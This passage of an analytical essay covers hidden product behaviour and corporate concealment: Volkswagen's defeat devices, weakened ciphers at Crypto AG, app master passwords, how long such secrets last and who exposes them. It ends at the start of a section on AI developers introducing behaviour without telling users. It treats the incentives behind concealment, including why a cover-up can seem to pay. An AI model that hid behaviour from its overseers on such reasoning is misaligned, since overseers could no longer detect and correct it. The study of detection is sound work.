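Dividing the work makes it even easier to take part, because people can contribute without knowing what is being hidden. Volkswagen developed the 2.0-litre engine in Germany, but an office in Michigan prepared the applications to the American regulators. A company representative signed a statement that the cars complied "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", and could have done so in good faith without ever having heard of the software. At Crypto AG, engineers received finished ciphers from outside and did not need to know who had designed them. A programmer at Practice Fusion could have built the menu of pain treatments without seeing the forecast of Purdue's extra sales.

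Some suppliers knew what they were building. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the engineering firm IAV knew that the cars broke American standards and worked with Volkswagen to design, test and implement the cheating software. IAV agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty. It matches the description of "Company A" in the plea agreement. A firm with Volkswagen as its half-owner and largest customer would find it very hard to turn down an order. But using a supplier also left Volkswagen with more evidence to worry about. In September 2015, at least two Volkswagen employees asked their counterparts at Company A to delete documents.

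### Does hiding pay?

It isn't clear that anyone at Volkswagen weighed the possible penalties when the fraud began. The prosecutor John Neal called it a "calculated offense" when the company pleaded guilty, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported, but the earliest estimate of fines mentioned in the plea agreement dates from April 2014, almost eight years after work on the software began.

The calculation itself is simple. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain against the punishment they expect. In the narrowest version, hiding a behaviour pays when

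G > p × F

where G is the gain, p the probability of being caught and F the cost of being caught.

For Volkswagen, F is reasonably well known. By early 2020 the company put the cost of the scandal at €31.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen says diesel scandal has cost it $3469B*. It recorded another €750.8 million for 2021 (Volkswagen's *Key events*) and €0.1 billion for 2025 (Volkswagen). Leaving out the other years, these total about €32 billion, or roughly €2,900 for each of 11 million cars.

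A manager in 2006 could not have known this and would have had to look at earlier cases, such as the 1998 truck-engine settlement, which cost the manufacturers about $1 billion, or some $770 per engine. The probabilities below are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. The other columns show how much a company would have to gain per vehicle for hiding the behaviour to be profitable.

| Assumed probability of being caught | Gain needed at Volkswagen's actual cost | Gain needed at the truck makers' cost |
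|---|---|---|
| 5% | €145 | $38 |
| 10% | €290 | $77 |
| 25% | €730 | $190 |
| 50% | €1,450 | $385 |
| 100% | €2,900 | $770 |

Volkswagen's gain is much harder to estimate. The American fine does not help, because prosecutors based it on victims' losses, which they put at $8.5 billion after halving the figure to allow for the risk of a trial. If cheating was worth 300 euros or dollars per vehicle, hiding it would have been profitable at Volkswagen's actual cost only if the chance of being caught was below about 10 per cent. At the truck makers' cost, it would have been profitable with a chance of up to 39 per cent. General Motors' 1995 settlement came to less than $100 per Cadillac, so at that cost a company would have profited even if it was certain to be caught.

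The gain may have been well above 300 per car in the United States, where Volkswagen could not legally have sold the cars without the deception. But the total penalty was about $15 billion, or roughly $26,000 for each American car. A company that expected to pay that much would have a financial reason to deceive regulators only if it was very likely to escape the penalty.

According to Volkswagen, the people handling the diesel emissions matter in the summer of 2015 expected costs broadly similar to those in other manufacturers' cases, and therefore manageable. An American law firm had advised them that the authorities had settled similar cases amicably. Volkswagen has an interest in this account, because investors have sued it for informing them too late, but the earlier settlements make the account believable.

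The formula also treats the company as one person who bears all the costs and cares about them equally whenever they fall due. Almost nine years passed between Supervisor B's decision in November 2006 and the EPA's public accusation. At an assumed discount rate of 10 per cent a year, €32 billion due in nine years is worth about €13.6 billion today. Supervisor B may have been planning over a much shorter period, as he left his post five months after the decision.

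Most of the money also comes from other people. Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash when it pleaded guilty, and the plea agreement barred it from deducting the criminal fine from its taxes or seeking reimbursement, so the fine fell on the company and ultimately its shareholders. By then it had dismissed six employees, suspended eight and disciplined three others. Under a settlement, the former head of Audi, Rupert Stadler, was to pay €4.1 million towards the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him (Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026)). In October 2026 a court in Celle declared the procedure behind the settlement invalid, so he may yet have to pay more (ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026)).

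A prison sentence probably deters managers better than a corporate fine, because they can't pass it on to shareholders. But it may come very late. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reported that Jens Hadler, who led Volkswagen's diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in May 2025. The judgment was still under appeal.

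Once the deception has begun, a large penalty can even encourage people to continue it, because confessing makes the penalty certain and keeping quiet might avoid it. Suppose a confession reduced the penalty by 20 per cent, about the discount Volkswagen received for cooperating, and the cover-up carried no extra punishment. Anyone who put the risk of discovery below 80 per cent would then expect a smaller penalty from staying silent. Volkswagen's supervisors chose concealment in 2014 after hearing how large the fines might be.

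Someone who hides a behaviour under a state's protection may face an expected penalty close to zero. The CIA and the BND ran Crypto AG together for more than two decades, and no official of either service is known to have faced charges for it, but Iran imprisoned Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen.

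## How is hidden behaviour found, and how long does it take?

A company deciding whether to hide a behaviour has to guess who might discover it and how soon. The table below covers fifteen cases whose starting year is known at least roughly. "First suspected" means the earliest recorded time that someone outside the group responsible suspected or knew about the behaviour.

| Case | Introduced | First suspected | Publicly established | Delay in years | Who found it |
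|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG's weakened ciphers | 1965 | by 1977 | 2020 | 55 | journalists, from leaked intelligence histories |
| TEA1 radio cipher | 1995 | by 2006 | 2023 | 28 | outside researchers |
| GEA-1 phone cipher | 1998 | unknown | 2021 | 23 | outside researchers |
| Lottery software | by 2005 | 2011 | 2017 | 12 | state investigators |
| Yandex's tracking | 2017 | unknown | 2025 | 8 | outside researchers |
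| Volkswagen diesels | 2008 | 2014 | 2015 | 7 | outside researchers, then regulators |
| Dual_EC in the US standard | 2006 | by 2005 | 2013 (not fully proved) | 7 | leak by a contractor |
| Honey's treatment of testers | by 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | 6 | outside researcher and a YouTuber |
| Practice Fusion's pain alert | 2016 | by 2018 | 2020 | 4 | prosecutors |
| Uber's Greyball | by 2014 | unknown | 2017 | 3 | employees and a newspaper |
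| Juniper's altered code | 2012 | 2015 | 2015 | 3 | the maker |
| Meta's tracking | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 1 | outside researchers |
| Lenovo and Superfish | 2014 | unknown | 2015 | 1 | outside researchers |
| Sony BMG's rootkit | 2005 | 2005 | 2005 | 0 | outside researcher, by accident |
| Sercomm's re-hidden router access | 2014 | 2014 | 2014 | 0 | outside researcher |

The delays range from less than a year to 55 years, with a median of six years. Each is a difference between calendar years, so it may be wrong by several months. The delays for Honey, Greyball and the lottery software are minimums, because the behaviour may have started before the earliest known date.

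The median delay depends heavily on which cases are in the table. Crypto AG, TEA1, GEA-1 and Dual_EC are all encryption designs that served an intelligence agency or satisfied export rules. These four have a median delay of more than 25 years, and without them the table's median falls to three years and its longest delay to 12. The table omits most of the undocumented router logins because nobody has published when the developers added them. It also omits the Newag trains, the only case in which a competitor started the investigation, because the company disputes the accusation.

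Outside researchers made nine of the fifteen discoveries. Juniper was the only company to find the problem itself, in a code review, but outsiders still had to analyse how the altered code let an eavesdropper in (for example, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*). Only the Greyball discovery started with employees.

Suspicion often came long before proof. Crypto AG's former research chief gave the Swiss police an accurate account in 1977, but the secret lasted another 43 years. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived Wikipedia article, someone raised the possibility of a backdoor in Dual_EC at a meeting of a standards group before NIST published the method as a standard.

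Europe also had an early warning about diesel cars. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2011 that the newest diesels it had tested emitted an average of 0.62 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, more than three times the limit. In 2013 it warned that modern cars could detect an emissions test. The Commission and the national governments could not agree on who should act. The road tests that finally exposed Volkswagen took place in the United States and were funded by a $70,000 grant.

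### Why the delays mislead

The table includes only hidden behaviours that were discovered, so the true typical delay must be longer. If five more products contained behaviours that nobody will ever find, including them would raise the median from six years to seven and a half. Including fifteen such products would raise it to at least 55 years. We cannot tell from the fifteen known cases how many undiscovered ones exist.

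Recent cases also look quicker to find than they should, because any that take decades to find haven't come out yet. The eight behaviours that seem to date from 2012 or later all came out within eight years, while the three from before 2000 took at least 23 years. Detection may have improved, but a behaviour introduced in 2014 that takes 25 years to find can't be counted before 2039.

The products in the table are also unusually easy to examine. Researchers could extract a cipher from a radio, drive a car with measuring equipment on board, or install a browser extension and watch it. They have much less to examine when the behaviour runs on a company's own computers, or when a function is visible but the reason for it is secret. Any doctor could see Practice Fusion's pain alert, but the proof that Purdue had paid for it was in contracts and e-mails. The table probably under-represents such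 cases.

Schneier and colleagues suggest that the time a weakness goes unnoticed gives a general sense of how well hidden it is. This measure is rough, because a flaw that nobody concealed can also go unnoticed for years if nobody looks in the right place. The Debian and Heartbleed flaws, both probably accidental, each lasted about two years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program whose source code anyone can read.

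### Who reveals corporate fraud?

Research on corporate fraud in general has much larger samples. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Its sample is the 216 shareholder lawsuits that remained from an initial 2,171 after the removal of smaller and foreign companies, dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and several other groups. Nearly all of the 216 were settled without an admission, so strictly speaking they are alleged frauds.

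The study used about 800 news articles for each case to establish who had set off the exposure, which was not always the person who became famous for it. It credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the Enron scandal, although the press called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower. By the same rule, the credit for exposing Volkswagen goes to the researchers who tested its cars on the road, not to the employee who told CARB the truth in August 2015.

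In roughly a third of the cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. Dyck and colleagues divide the remaining 152 as follows:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator | 7% |
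| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The short sellers' share is partly inferred. Short sellers rarely announce themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them with exposing a case if bets against the company had been unusually large in the three months before the exposure. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to about a quarter.

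Money seems to make a considerable difference to whether employees report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of those in other industries.

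Dyck and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference. Healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous suits, so the rewards had apparently not encouraged many false accusations. The difference remained after they controlled for regulation and for the industry's typical number of management layers. However, the finding rests on few cases, since employees revealed only about 27 of the frauds in the sample.

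Without a reward, an employee has little to gain from speaking out. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Congress introduced legal protection for whistleblowers in 2002, but it had no visible effect on how many came forward. A new auditing standard that year may have worked better. It gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of discoveries rose from 6 to 24 per cent.

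These results apply only partly to hidden product functions. The sample consists of frauds that led shareholders to sue, and a concealed login or a weak cipher may never affect the share price. The study has no category for independent product testers, although they are the most common discoverers in the table of delays, presumably because outsiders can buy and examine a product but not a company's accounts. The finding on rewards is the most likely to apply, because it concerns people who already know the secret. Dyck and colleagues also point out that they could not observe frauds that nobody caught (they published an estimate of the undetected share in 2024).

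Employees look even more important in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest edition of the *Report to the Nations* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips and customers 21 per cent. External audits uncovered about 2 per cent of the frauds.

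The typical fraud in the survey lasted 12 months. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report suspicions found frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for organisations without one. Seniority made a bigger difference, with frauds by ordinary employees lasting 8 months and those by owners or executives lasting 23 months.

But ACFE studies people who enrich themselves at their employer's expense. That describes Eddie Tipton and his lottery software fairly well, but not Volkswagen, where the company was supposed to benefit. An employer that is losing money wants its staff to report the fraud, whereas an employee who reports a function that managers have approved may be reporting it to the people responsible. Stolen money also tends to leave a gap in accounts that somebody checks. A hidden function in a product can leave no such gap, which may be one reason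 the median time to discovery in the table of product cases is six times as long. Neither median includes cases that are still undiscovered.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

Dozens of people knew about Volkswagen's software, and it seems natural to expect one of them to talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon that should happen. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. For a group of constant size, his formula is

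L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the probability that the secret has leaked after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. φ combines these individual chances into a yearly leak rate for the group. The formula does not include discovery by outsiders.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: the NSA's internet surveillance programme PRISM, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did, and worked backwards to p. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees over six years, which gave a p of about 4.09 in a million.

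With that value, φ is about 0.0051 for a secret kept by 1,257 people. Over ten years this adds up to 0.051, which makes L, the risk of exposure, 5 per cent. The FBI case gave a p about 60 times higher, which raises the risk for the same number of people over the same period to 93 per cent. The estimate is therefore of little use unless one knows which of the three scandals a new secret resembles.

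Readers found a mathematical error in Grimes's original equation within days. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the equation was wrong for groups that shrink over time, for example because members die. It made the probability of exposure fall after some years, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016) replaced the equation in *Correction*. The results for groups of constant size, on which his conclusions rested, did not change.

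The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raised more basic objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues that exposed secrets can't show how long secrets last in general, because nobody knows how many remain hidden. Grimes had conceded that this might make his estimate of p too high. Hagen also objects that the three scandals have little in common and that Grimes counted whole workforces instead of the people who knew. Counting too many people makes p too low, and there is no way to tell which of the two errors is larger.

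Another philosopher, M Dentith, objected in 2019 that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Hagen accepts this only partly, because all three people worked in or for the organisations involved and could learn things outsiders could not.

The Crypto AG case contradicts another of the model's assumptions, that a single leak ends a secret. The company's secret survived the research chief's statement to the police, Hans Bühler's statements to journalists and the *Baltimore Sun*'s report.

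The product cases involve far smaller groups than the ones Grimes considered. For 40 people over nine years, roughly Volkswagen's situation, his formula gives a leak probability of between 0.15 and 8 per cent, depending on the value of p. For Greyball, with 50 people over three years, it gives less than 4 per cent, yet employees did talk to the *New York Times*. That one leak doesn't refute the estimate, and the model gives no reason to expect that a secret known to a few dozen people will leak within a decade. At Volkswagen, outsiders with measuring equipment uncovered the secret.

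### What certification caught and missed

At least five of the fifteen cases involved some form of official approval, and none of those approvals uncovered the hidden behaviour. American regulators certified Volkswagen's diesels year after year, an independent laboratory certified the lottery software, and Practice Fusion's software had a government certificate while the pain alert was running.

Official validation made the problem with Dual_EC worse. The standard allowed companies to replace the suspicious curve points with their own, but according to *Dual EC DRBG*, they could obtain the important government validation only if they used the original points. A cautious company would have had to give up the certificate to use the safer version.

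Juniper did use its own point, but its public certification documents did not mention Dual_EC and listed a different algorithm. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted this in comments included in Muffett's blog post *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*. A customer who relied on those documents would not have known that the firewalls contained the questionable generator.

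This record probably understates how much hidden behaviour certification prevents, because it includes only cases that reached customers. A manufacturer that expects a test to expose a hidden function may never build it, and a regulator may stop a product before it goes on sale.

Once regulators were suspicious, they could use certification to put pressure on manufacturers. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The same pressure failed with Audi's larger engine because CARB accepted a false assurance.

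## How common is it?

The cases described so far are not enough to calculate a rate, because for most products nobody has counted the companies that sold something similar and hid nothing. The cases also leave out any behaviour that is still undiscovered, and a few of them may be honest mistakes.

### Companies, cars or functions?

A rate also depends on what one counts. In the English diesel trial, for example, Lady Justice Cockerill examined a fixed set of 20 cars. She based her decision on a narrow definition of a defeat device, limited to functions meant to detect the test, but she also recorded what she would have found under a broader one.

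| Counted by | Narrow definition | Broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer group | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Sample vehicle | 3 of 20 (15%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Challenged function | 2 of about 40 (5%) | 12 of 32 (38%), without Ford |

Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, reported in 2026 that Cockerill upheld one of ten allegations against Mercedes, one of six against Peugeot-Citroën and none against Ford, Renault or Nissan. According to the High Court's summary, each of the lead manufacturers would have had at least one defeat device under the broader definition.

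The rate by manufacturer is the highest because a large company sells many models with many functions, and one bad function is enough to count against it. That rate helps a regulator decide which companies to watch, but the rate by vehicle is more useful to someone buying a single car.

How common the behaviour appears can depend almost entirely on how it is defined. Cockerill observed in her full judgment that, under the claimants' reading of the law, all or nearly all European diesels of the period would have a defeat device. Some manufacturers argued for a reading that would have allowed them almost anything in a car that passed the test.

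One of Renault's functions counts only under the broader definition, because the claimants had never alleged that it recognised the test. Below 17°C, it switched some cars to a less effective way of recirculating exhaust. Renault's documents nonetheless suggested that it had picked 17°C so that the cleaner mode would always run during the official test, with a one-degree margin in case a sensor was slightly inaccurate. Cockerill found no evidence of a significant safety risk that would explain the switch. In a German test below 17°C, a car on the official driving cycle emitted about 16 times the limit.

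By contrast, the Mercedes function that failed the narrow test counts as a deliberate attempt to detect a test, but there is no proof that it harmed anyone. Leigh Day notes that Cockerill was not persuaded that it made any difference to nitrogen oxide emissions in the car she examined.

These percentages do not apply to diesel cars in general. The parties agreed on the 20 vehicles instead of drawing them at random. The court had chosen the manufacturers partly to cover a range of technologies, and Volkswagen was not one of those manufacturers.

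### Corporate fraud and the fall of Arthur Andersen

The best estimate of how much misconduct stays hidden comes from company accounts. It is the work of the same three economists who studied who exposes corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, started from a simple relationship:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ detection share

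The *detection share* is the fraction of all real cases that ever become known. It is hard to measure for fraud because the number of undetected frauds is unknown, but the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen made an estimate possible.

In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar fraud.

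Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001, before the extra scrutiny could have deterred them, and that came out by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients. If both assumptions hold, the share of frauds detected in normal times is the exposure rate among the other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's clients. For example, if 6 per cent of Andersen's clients and 2 per cent of the others had been exposed, the share would be one third.

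They did this for four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases in the experiment | Detection share | Companies caught, average year | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 21 | 0.29 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Corrected accounts, without clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 13.5% | 41% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 | 3.4% | 10% |
| Enforcement actions by the SEC, the securities regulator | 59 | 0.52 | 2.6% | 8% |

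The last column uses a detection share of 0.33 for every row, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Dyck and colleagues obtained it by combining the first two measures, because a new auditor is most likely to catch accounting problems. Their main conclusion, based on the lawsuits, is that 10 per cent of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14 per cent.

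The assumption about Andersen's clients holds up fairly well. On eight indicators of misconduct for 1998–2000, they looked no worse than other companies. In 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, their exposure rate was not significantly different. The assumption that every fraud came out is surely too optimistic, as the economists themselves say. If some frauds stayed hidden despite the scrutiny, the real detection share is lower than 0.33 and fraud is more common than estimated.

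The estimate also applies a detection share measured on accounting problems to securities fraud of every kind, which is more doubtful. Using the detection share for lawsuits, 0.47, lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to about 7. Other methods give very different results. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by Zakolyukina in which only 6 per cent of accounting manipulation is detected and 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts. Dividing the 3.4 per cent of companies caught in lawsuits by 0.06 would give 57 per cent, although her model covers broader and often milder misconduct. *Fraud Power Laws*, a later accounting paper, cites the same work for an estimate that 10 to 22 per cent of firms misreport each year. The 73 per cent figure is probably higher because a chief executive has many years in which to misreport at least once.

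The 10 per cent includes many companies whose frauds began in earlier years. The 241 frauds behind the lawsuit figure lasted about two years on average, so roughly 5 per cent of companies would start a fraud in a given year.

How much of this was deliberate is unclear, because these are only alleged frauds, as in the economists' earlier study. If only half the cases involved intentional deception, the estimate would also fall by half. A fuller version of the formula is therefore

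true rate = recorded rate × genuine share ÷ detection share

where the *genuine share* is the fraction of recorded cases that really are what the list calls them. People who correct for undiscovered cases often forget this factor, which works in the opposite direction.

The lawsuits concern concealment, since each alleges that a company misled its investors, but the harm is to shareholders and most of the cases have nothing to do with products. In about a third of the lawsuits in the economists' earlier sample, the company had failed to tell investors about an underlying offence, such as price fixing. A case like Volkswagen's would belong in that group. The data also end in 2005, only a few years after Congress tightened the rules on company accounts.

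### Hidden functions in 150,000 apps

For software, a rate can be calculated because researchers have counted hidden behaviour in a known number of apps. *Automatic Uncovering of Hidden Behaviors From Input Validation in Mobile Apps* (Zhao, Zuo and colleagues, 2020) examined the 100,000 most installed free apps in Google's Android store, the top 20,000 in the Chinese company Baidu's store, and 30,000 apps pre-installed on Samsung phones.

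Their program, InputScope, looked for places where an app compares what the user types with something else. It classified a fixed word in the app's code as a master password if the app accepted it in place of the password the owner chose. A single fixed word that opened a function was classified as an access key, and several words that each started a different action were secret commands. If every word on a list led to the same refusal, the list was a blacklist.

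InputScope flagged 12,706 of the 150,000 apps, or 8.5 per cent, for access keys, master passwords or secret commands. The rate was 6.9 per cent in Google's store, 5.3 per cent in Baidu's and 16 per cent among the apps installed on Samsung phones. The Samsung apps came from more than 1,000 versions of the phones' software, so some may be near-copies of one another. The overall rate also rises to 16 per cent if we count only the 79,839 apps that compared typed text with anything more than an empty field.

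Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 of the flagged apps by hand and found eight false alarms, including two harmless jokes by the programmers. If the same share of all flagged apps were false alarms, the overall rate would fall from 8.5 to about 7 per cent. The program also could not detect checks written in the phone's native machine code or in web pages inside an app, or secret words that an app fetched from a server.

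This is a count of undocumented features with triggers, judged by the questions about intent, concealment, harm and triggers. Somebody wrote each feature on purpose, and users did not know about them. But the most common use of the secret commands was debugging, and the researchers attribute many of the findings to developers who forgot to remove test code or assumed nobody would read it. Some functions could harm only the developer. For example, users of a translation app with more than a million installations could type a code to remove the advertising instead of paying $12.99.

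The 501 apps with a master password, 0.33 per cent of the sample, come closer to harmful backdoors. One had more than ten million installations and was supposed to protect a lost phone, but anyone with the fixed password could open apps that the owner had locked remotely. The researchers inspected ten of the 501 and found no false alarms. Even so, a developer may have added the password to help customers who had locked themselves out.

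The word lists are probably more deliberate than the access keys, because a filter is useful to the company only while it stays in the released app. InputScope found word lists in 4,028 apps, or 2.7 per cent. Most of the 20 lists the researchers read blocked insults, and few users would call that harmful. The Chinese lists also blocked political subjects, such as the names of leaders and references to protests.

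### European diesels after the court rulings

The highest rates come from diesel cars. The ICCT, which had started the work that exposed Volkswagen, later gathered test results for cars approved before the EU began to require road tests in 2017. *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (Meyer, Bernard and colleagues, 2023) uses these results to assess how many of the cars probably had a defeat device under the EU court's strict reading of the law.

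The study used two thresholds for nitrogen oxide emissions. Above the "suspicious" level a prohibited device was likely, and above the "extreme" level, usually three or four times the legal limit, it was almost certain. Governments had run about 1,400 tests under controlled conditions. Emissions exceeded the suspicious level in 77 per cent of the tests on the newer generation of cars and 85 per cent of those on the older one, and exceeded the extreme level in about 42 per cent of all the tests.

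Counting by model gives higher figures. Of 219 models that governments had tested, 209 (95 per cent) had at least one suspicious result and 151 (69 per cent) had at least one extreme one. This is partly because a model tested ten times has ten chances to exceed the threshold. The figures by car are less complete. Dealers sold some 53 million of these diesels between 2009 and 2019, and the FIA Foundation's *True data supports revelation that 13 million vehicles on Europe’s roads* puts the number still in use with suspicious emissions at 19 million, including 13 million from models with extreme emissions.

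High emissions are indirect evidence, because a worn part or an unusually demanding test can also cause them. The evidence is more direct for 66 models whose manufacturers had told regulators how the pollution controls worked. Meyer and colleagues interpret the rulings to mean that the functions these manufacturers disclosed are illegal. Most of those functions weakened the controls in cold weather.

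The study is a strong measure of harm but a much weaker measure of deception. The pollution is real whatever the manufacturers intended, and the report cites an estimate that emissions from diesel vehicles on Europe's roads, including lawful emissions, contributed to 35,400 early deaths in 2015. A function that responds to cold weather has a trigger, but the manufacturer may have believed the function was lawful, and before 2016 had no duty to describe it.

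The result also depends on a contested legal definition. Fountain Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026) reports that Cockerill declined to follow the EU court's later rulings, partly because they seemed to her to contain errors. Several environmental funders paid for the ICCT's study, and the ICCT took legal advice on its scope from ClientEarth, which campaigns on environmental law. The choice of thresholds involved judgement, but the funding and advice are no reason to doubt the measurements.

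In the same generations of European diesels, 95 per cent of models showed a likely breach of the EU rules, and 15 per cent of one small sample had a function designed around the test. Renault's documents suggest that the 15 per cent figure somewhat understates deliberate deception.

### Diesel cars in the United States, worked through

Six companies sold new diesel cars, sport utility vehicles or light pickup trucks in the United States in model years 2009 to 2016: BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover and Volkswagen. The group is small and its cases are well documented, so readers can follow the whole calculation.

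Two of the six pleaded guilty to cheating on these vehicles: Volkswagen and, through its American subsidiary, Fiat Chrysler. Daimler settled without admitting anything, so it is left out of the count for now. The recorded rate is therefore two in six, or 33 per cent. Both companies admitted intent, so the genuine share is 1 and only the detection share has to be assumed.

| Assumed detection share | Calculation | Makers with a device | Rate |
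|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 67% | 2 ÷ 0.67 | 3 | 50% |
| 33%, as for corporate fraud | 2 ÷ 0.33 | 6 | 100% |

The low end of the range for corporate fraud is 24 per cent detected, which would imply more than eight guilty makers out of six. The share detected in this group must have been at least a third, because there were only six companies. A detection rate from one field can therefore give impossible results in another, especially when the numbers are this small.

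The detection share here was probably high. After Volkswagen was exposed in September 2015, regulators re-examined diesel cars they had already approved, much as Andersen's clients came under new scrutiny after the Enron scandal. A device as blatant as Volkswagen's would have been hard to hide from them. Subtler ones may have gone undetected, and Daimler may have had one that it never admitted. Counting Daimler gives three makers out of six, the same result as assuming a detection share of 67 per cent. A range of 33 to 50 per cent of makers therefore seems reasonable, though the true figure could be higher.

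The same events look much rarer when counted by vehicle or by year. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 of the affected vehicles in the United States and Fiat Chrysler just over 100,000. Americans bought more than 100 million new cars and light trucks in those years, so fewer than one in a hundred had an admitted defeat device. Over eight model years, the six makers had at most 48 chances to start cheating, one per maker per year. Two makers did so, a rate of at least 4 per cent a year. Including Ford and Nissan, which sold diesels only in heavier pickups and vans, would lower the share of makers that cheated to 25 per cent.

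The result is also weak evidence about companies outside the group. The six are not a random sample. People pick American diesels for such a calculation because of the Volkswagen scandal, so the group was bound to include at least one offender. Even if the six were a random sample of firms in a similar position, two offenders out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 4 and 78 per cent.

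### Choosing a reference class

A rate's *reference class* is the group of past cases it is calculated from, and the choice of that group affects the answer more than any correction for undiscovered cases. In the studies above, a plausible change in the detection share changes a rate by a factor of two or three, while switching the reference class from Android apps with a master password to European diesels with suspicious emissions changes it by a factor of almost 300.

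Much of that difference reflects what the companies stood to gain. Diesel makers faced a rule that was expensive to meet and a test whose details they knew in advance. Intelligence services badly wanted to listen to the customers of cipher machine makers, and according to Crypto Museum's list, they owned or controlled 17 of 19 such makers, including Crypto AG. That list probably overstates the rate, because it draws on the files of agencies that had little reason to mention firms they never dealt with. Most app developers have no comparable reason to hide harmful behaviour.

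An average over all these groups would therefore be useless. A better reference class consists of companies with a similar motive, opportunity and chance of being caught, even if there are only a few of them. An estimate based on so few companies is less precise, as in the case of the six diesel makers.

The ranges below are the ones the evidence can support.

| Reference class | What the rate counts | Range |
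|---|---|---|
| Large listed US companies, 1998–2005 | alleged securities fraud under way in a given year | 7–14% |
| Popular free apps in two Android stores, 2019 | undocumented function that typed text unlocks | 4–7% |
| All 150,000 Android apps searched | master password | about 0.3% |
| European diesel models approved before road testing | likely breach of the EU's rules | 70–95% |
| Sample cars in the English trial | function designed to detect the test | 3–38% |
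| Makers of diesel cars sold in the US, model years 2009–2016 | intentional defeat device | 33–50% |

The range for the English trial is the statistical uncertainty around three cars in 20, and would be valid only if the parties had drawn the cars at random. The range for the Android stores accounts for false alarms but not for functions that the program could not detect.

No defensible rate exists for several of the most worrying kinds of hidden behaviour, including deliberate backdoors in routers and firewalls. Vulnerability catalogues don't help, because a count of their entries under hidden functionality would cover only reported products and leave out those examined and found clean. The count would also rise whenever researchers looked harder, and it would mix forgotten test logins with sabotage.

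No one can estimate how often states order weaknesses in today's commercial encryption, because the known cases took decades to come out. The rate for lone insiders can't be calculated without knowing how many employees had both the access and a motive, and that number is missing. How often software secretly favours a paying sponsor is also unknown, because the public record does not show how many other vendors sold something like Practice Fusion's pain alert.

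## Has an AI developer shipped hidden behaviour?

The public record already contains at least four cases, between February 2025 and July 2026, in which someone at an AI developer deliberately introduced behaviour without telling users. This is despite there being far fewer AI developers than app makers, and most of their products being only a few years old. Two of the cases involve Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and two involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic had described one of its two in a public document before anyone complained.

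### Claude Fable 5

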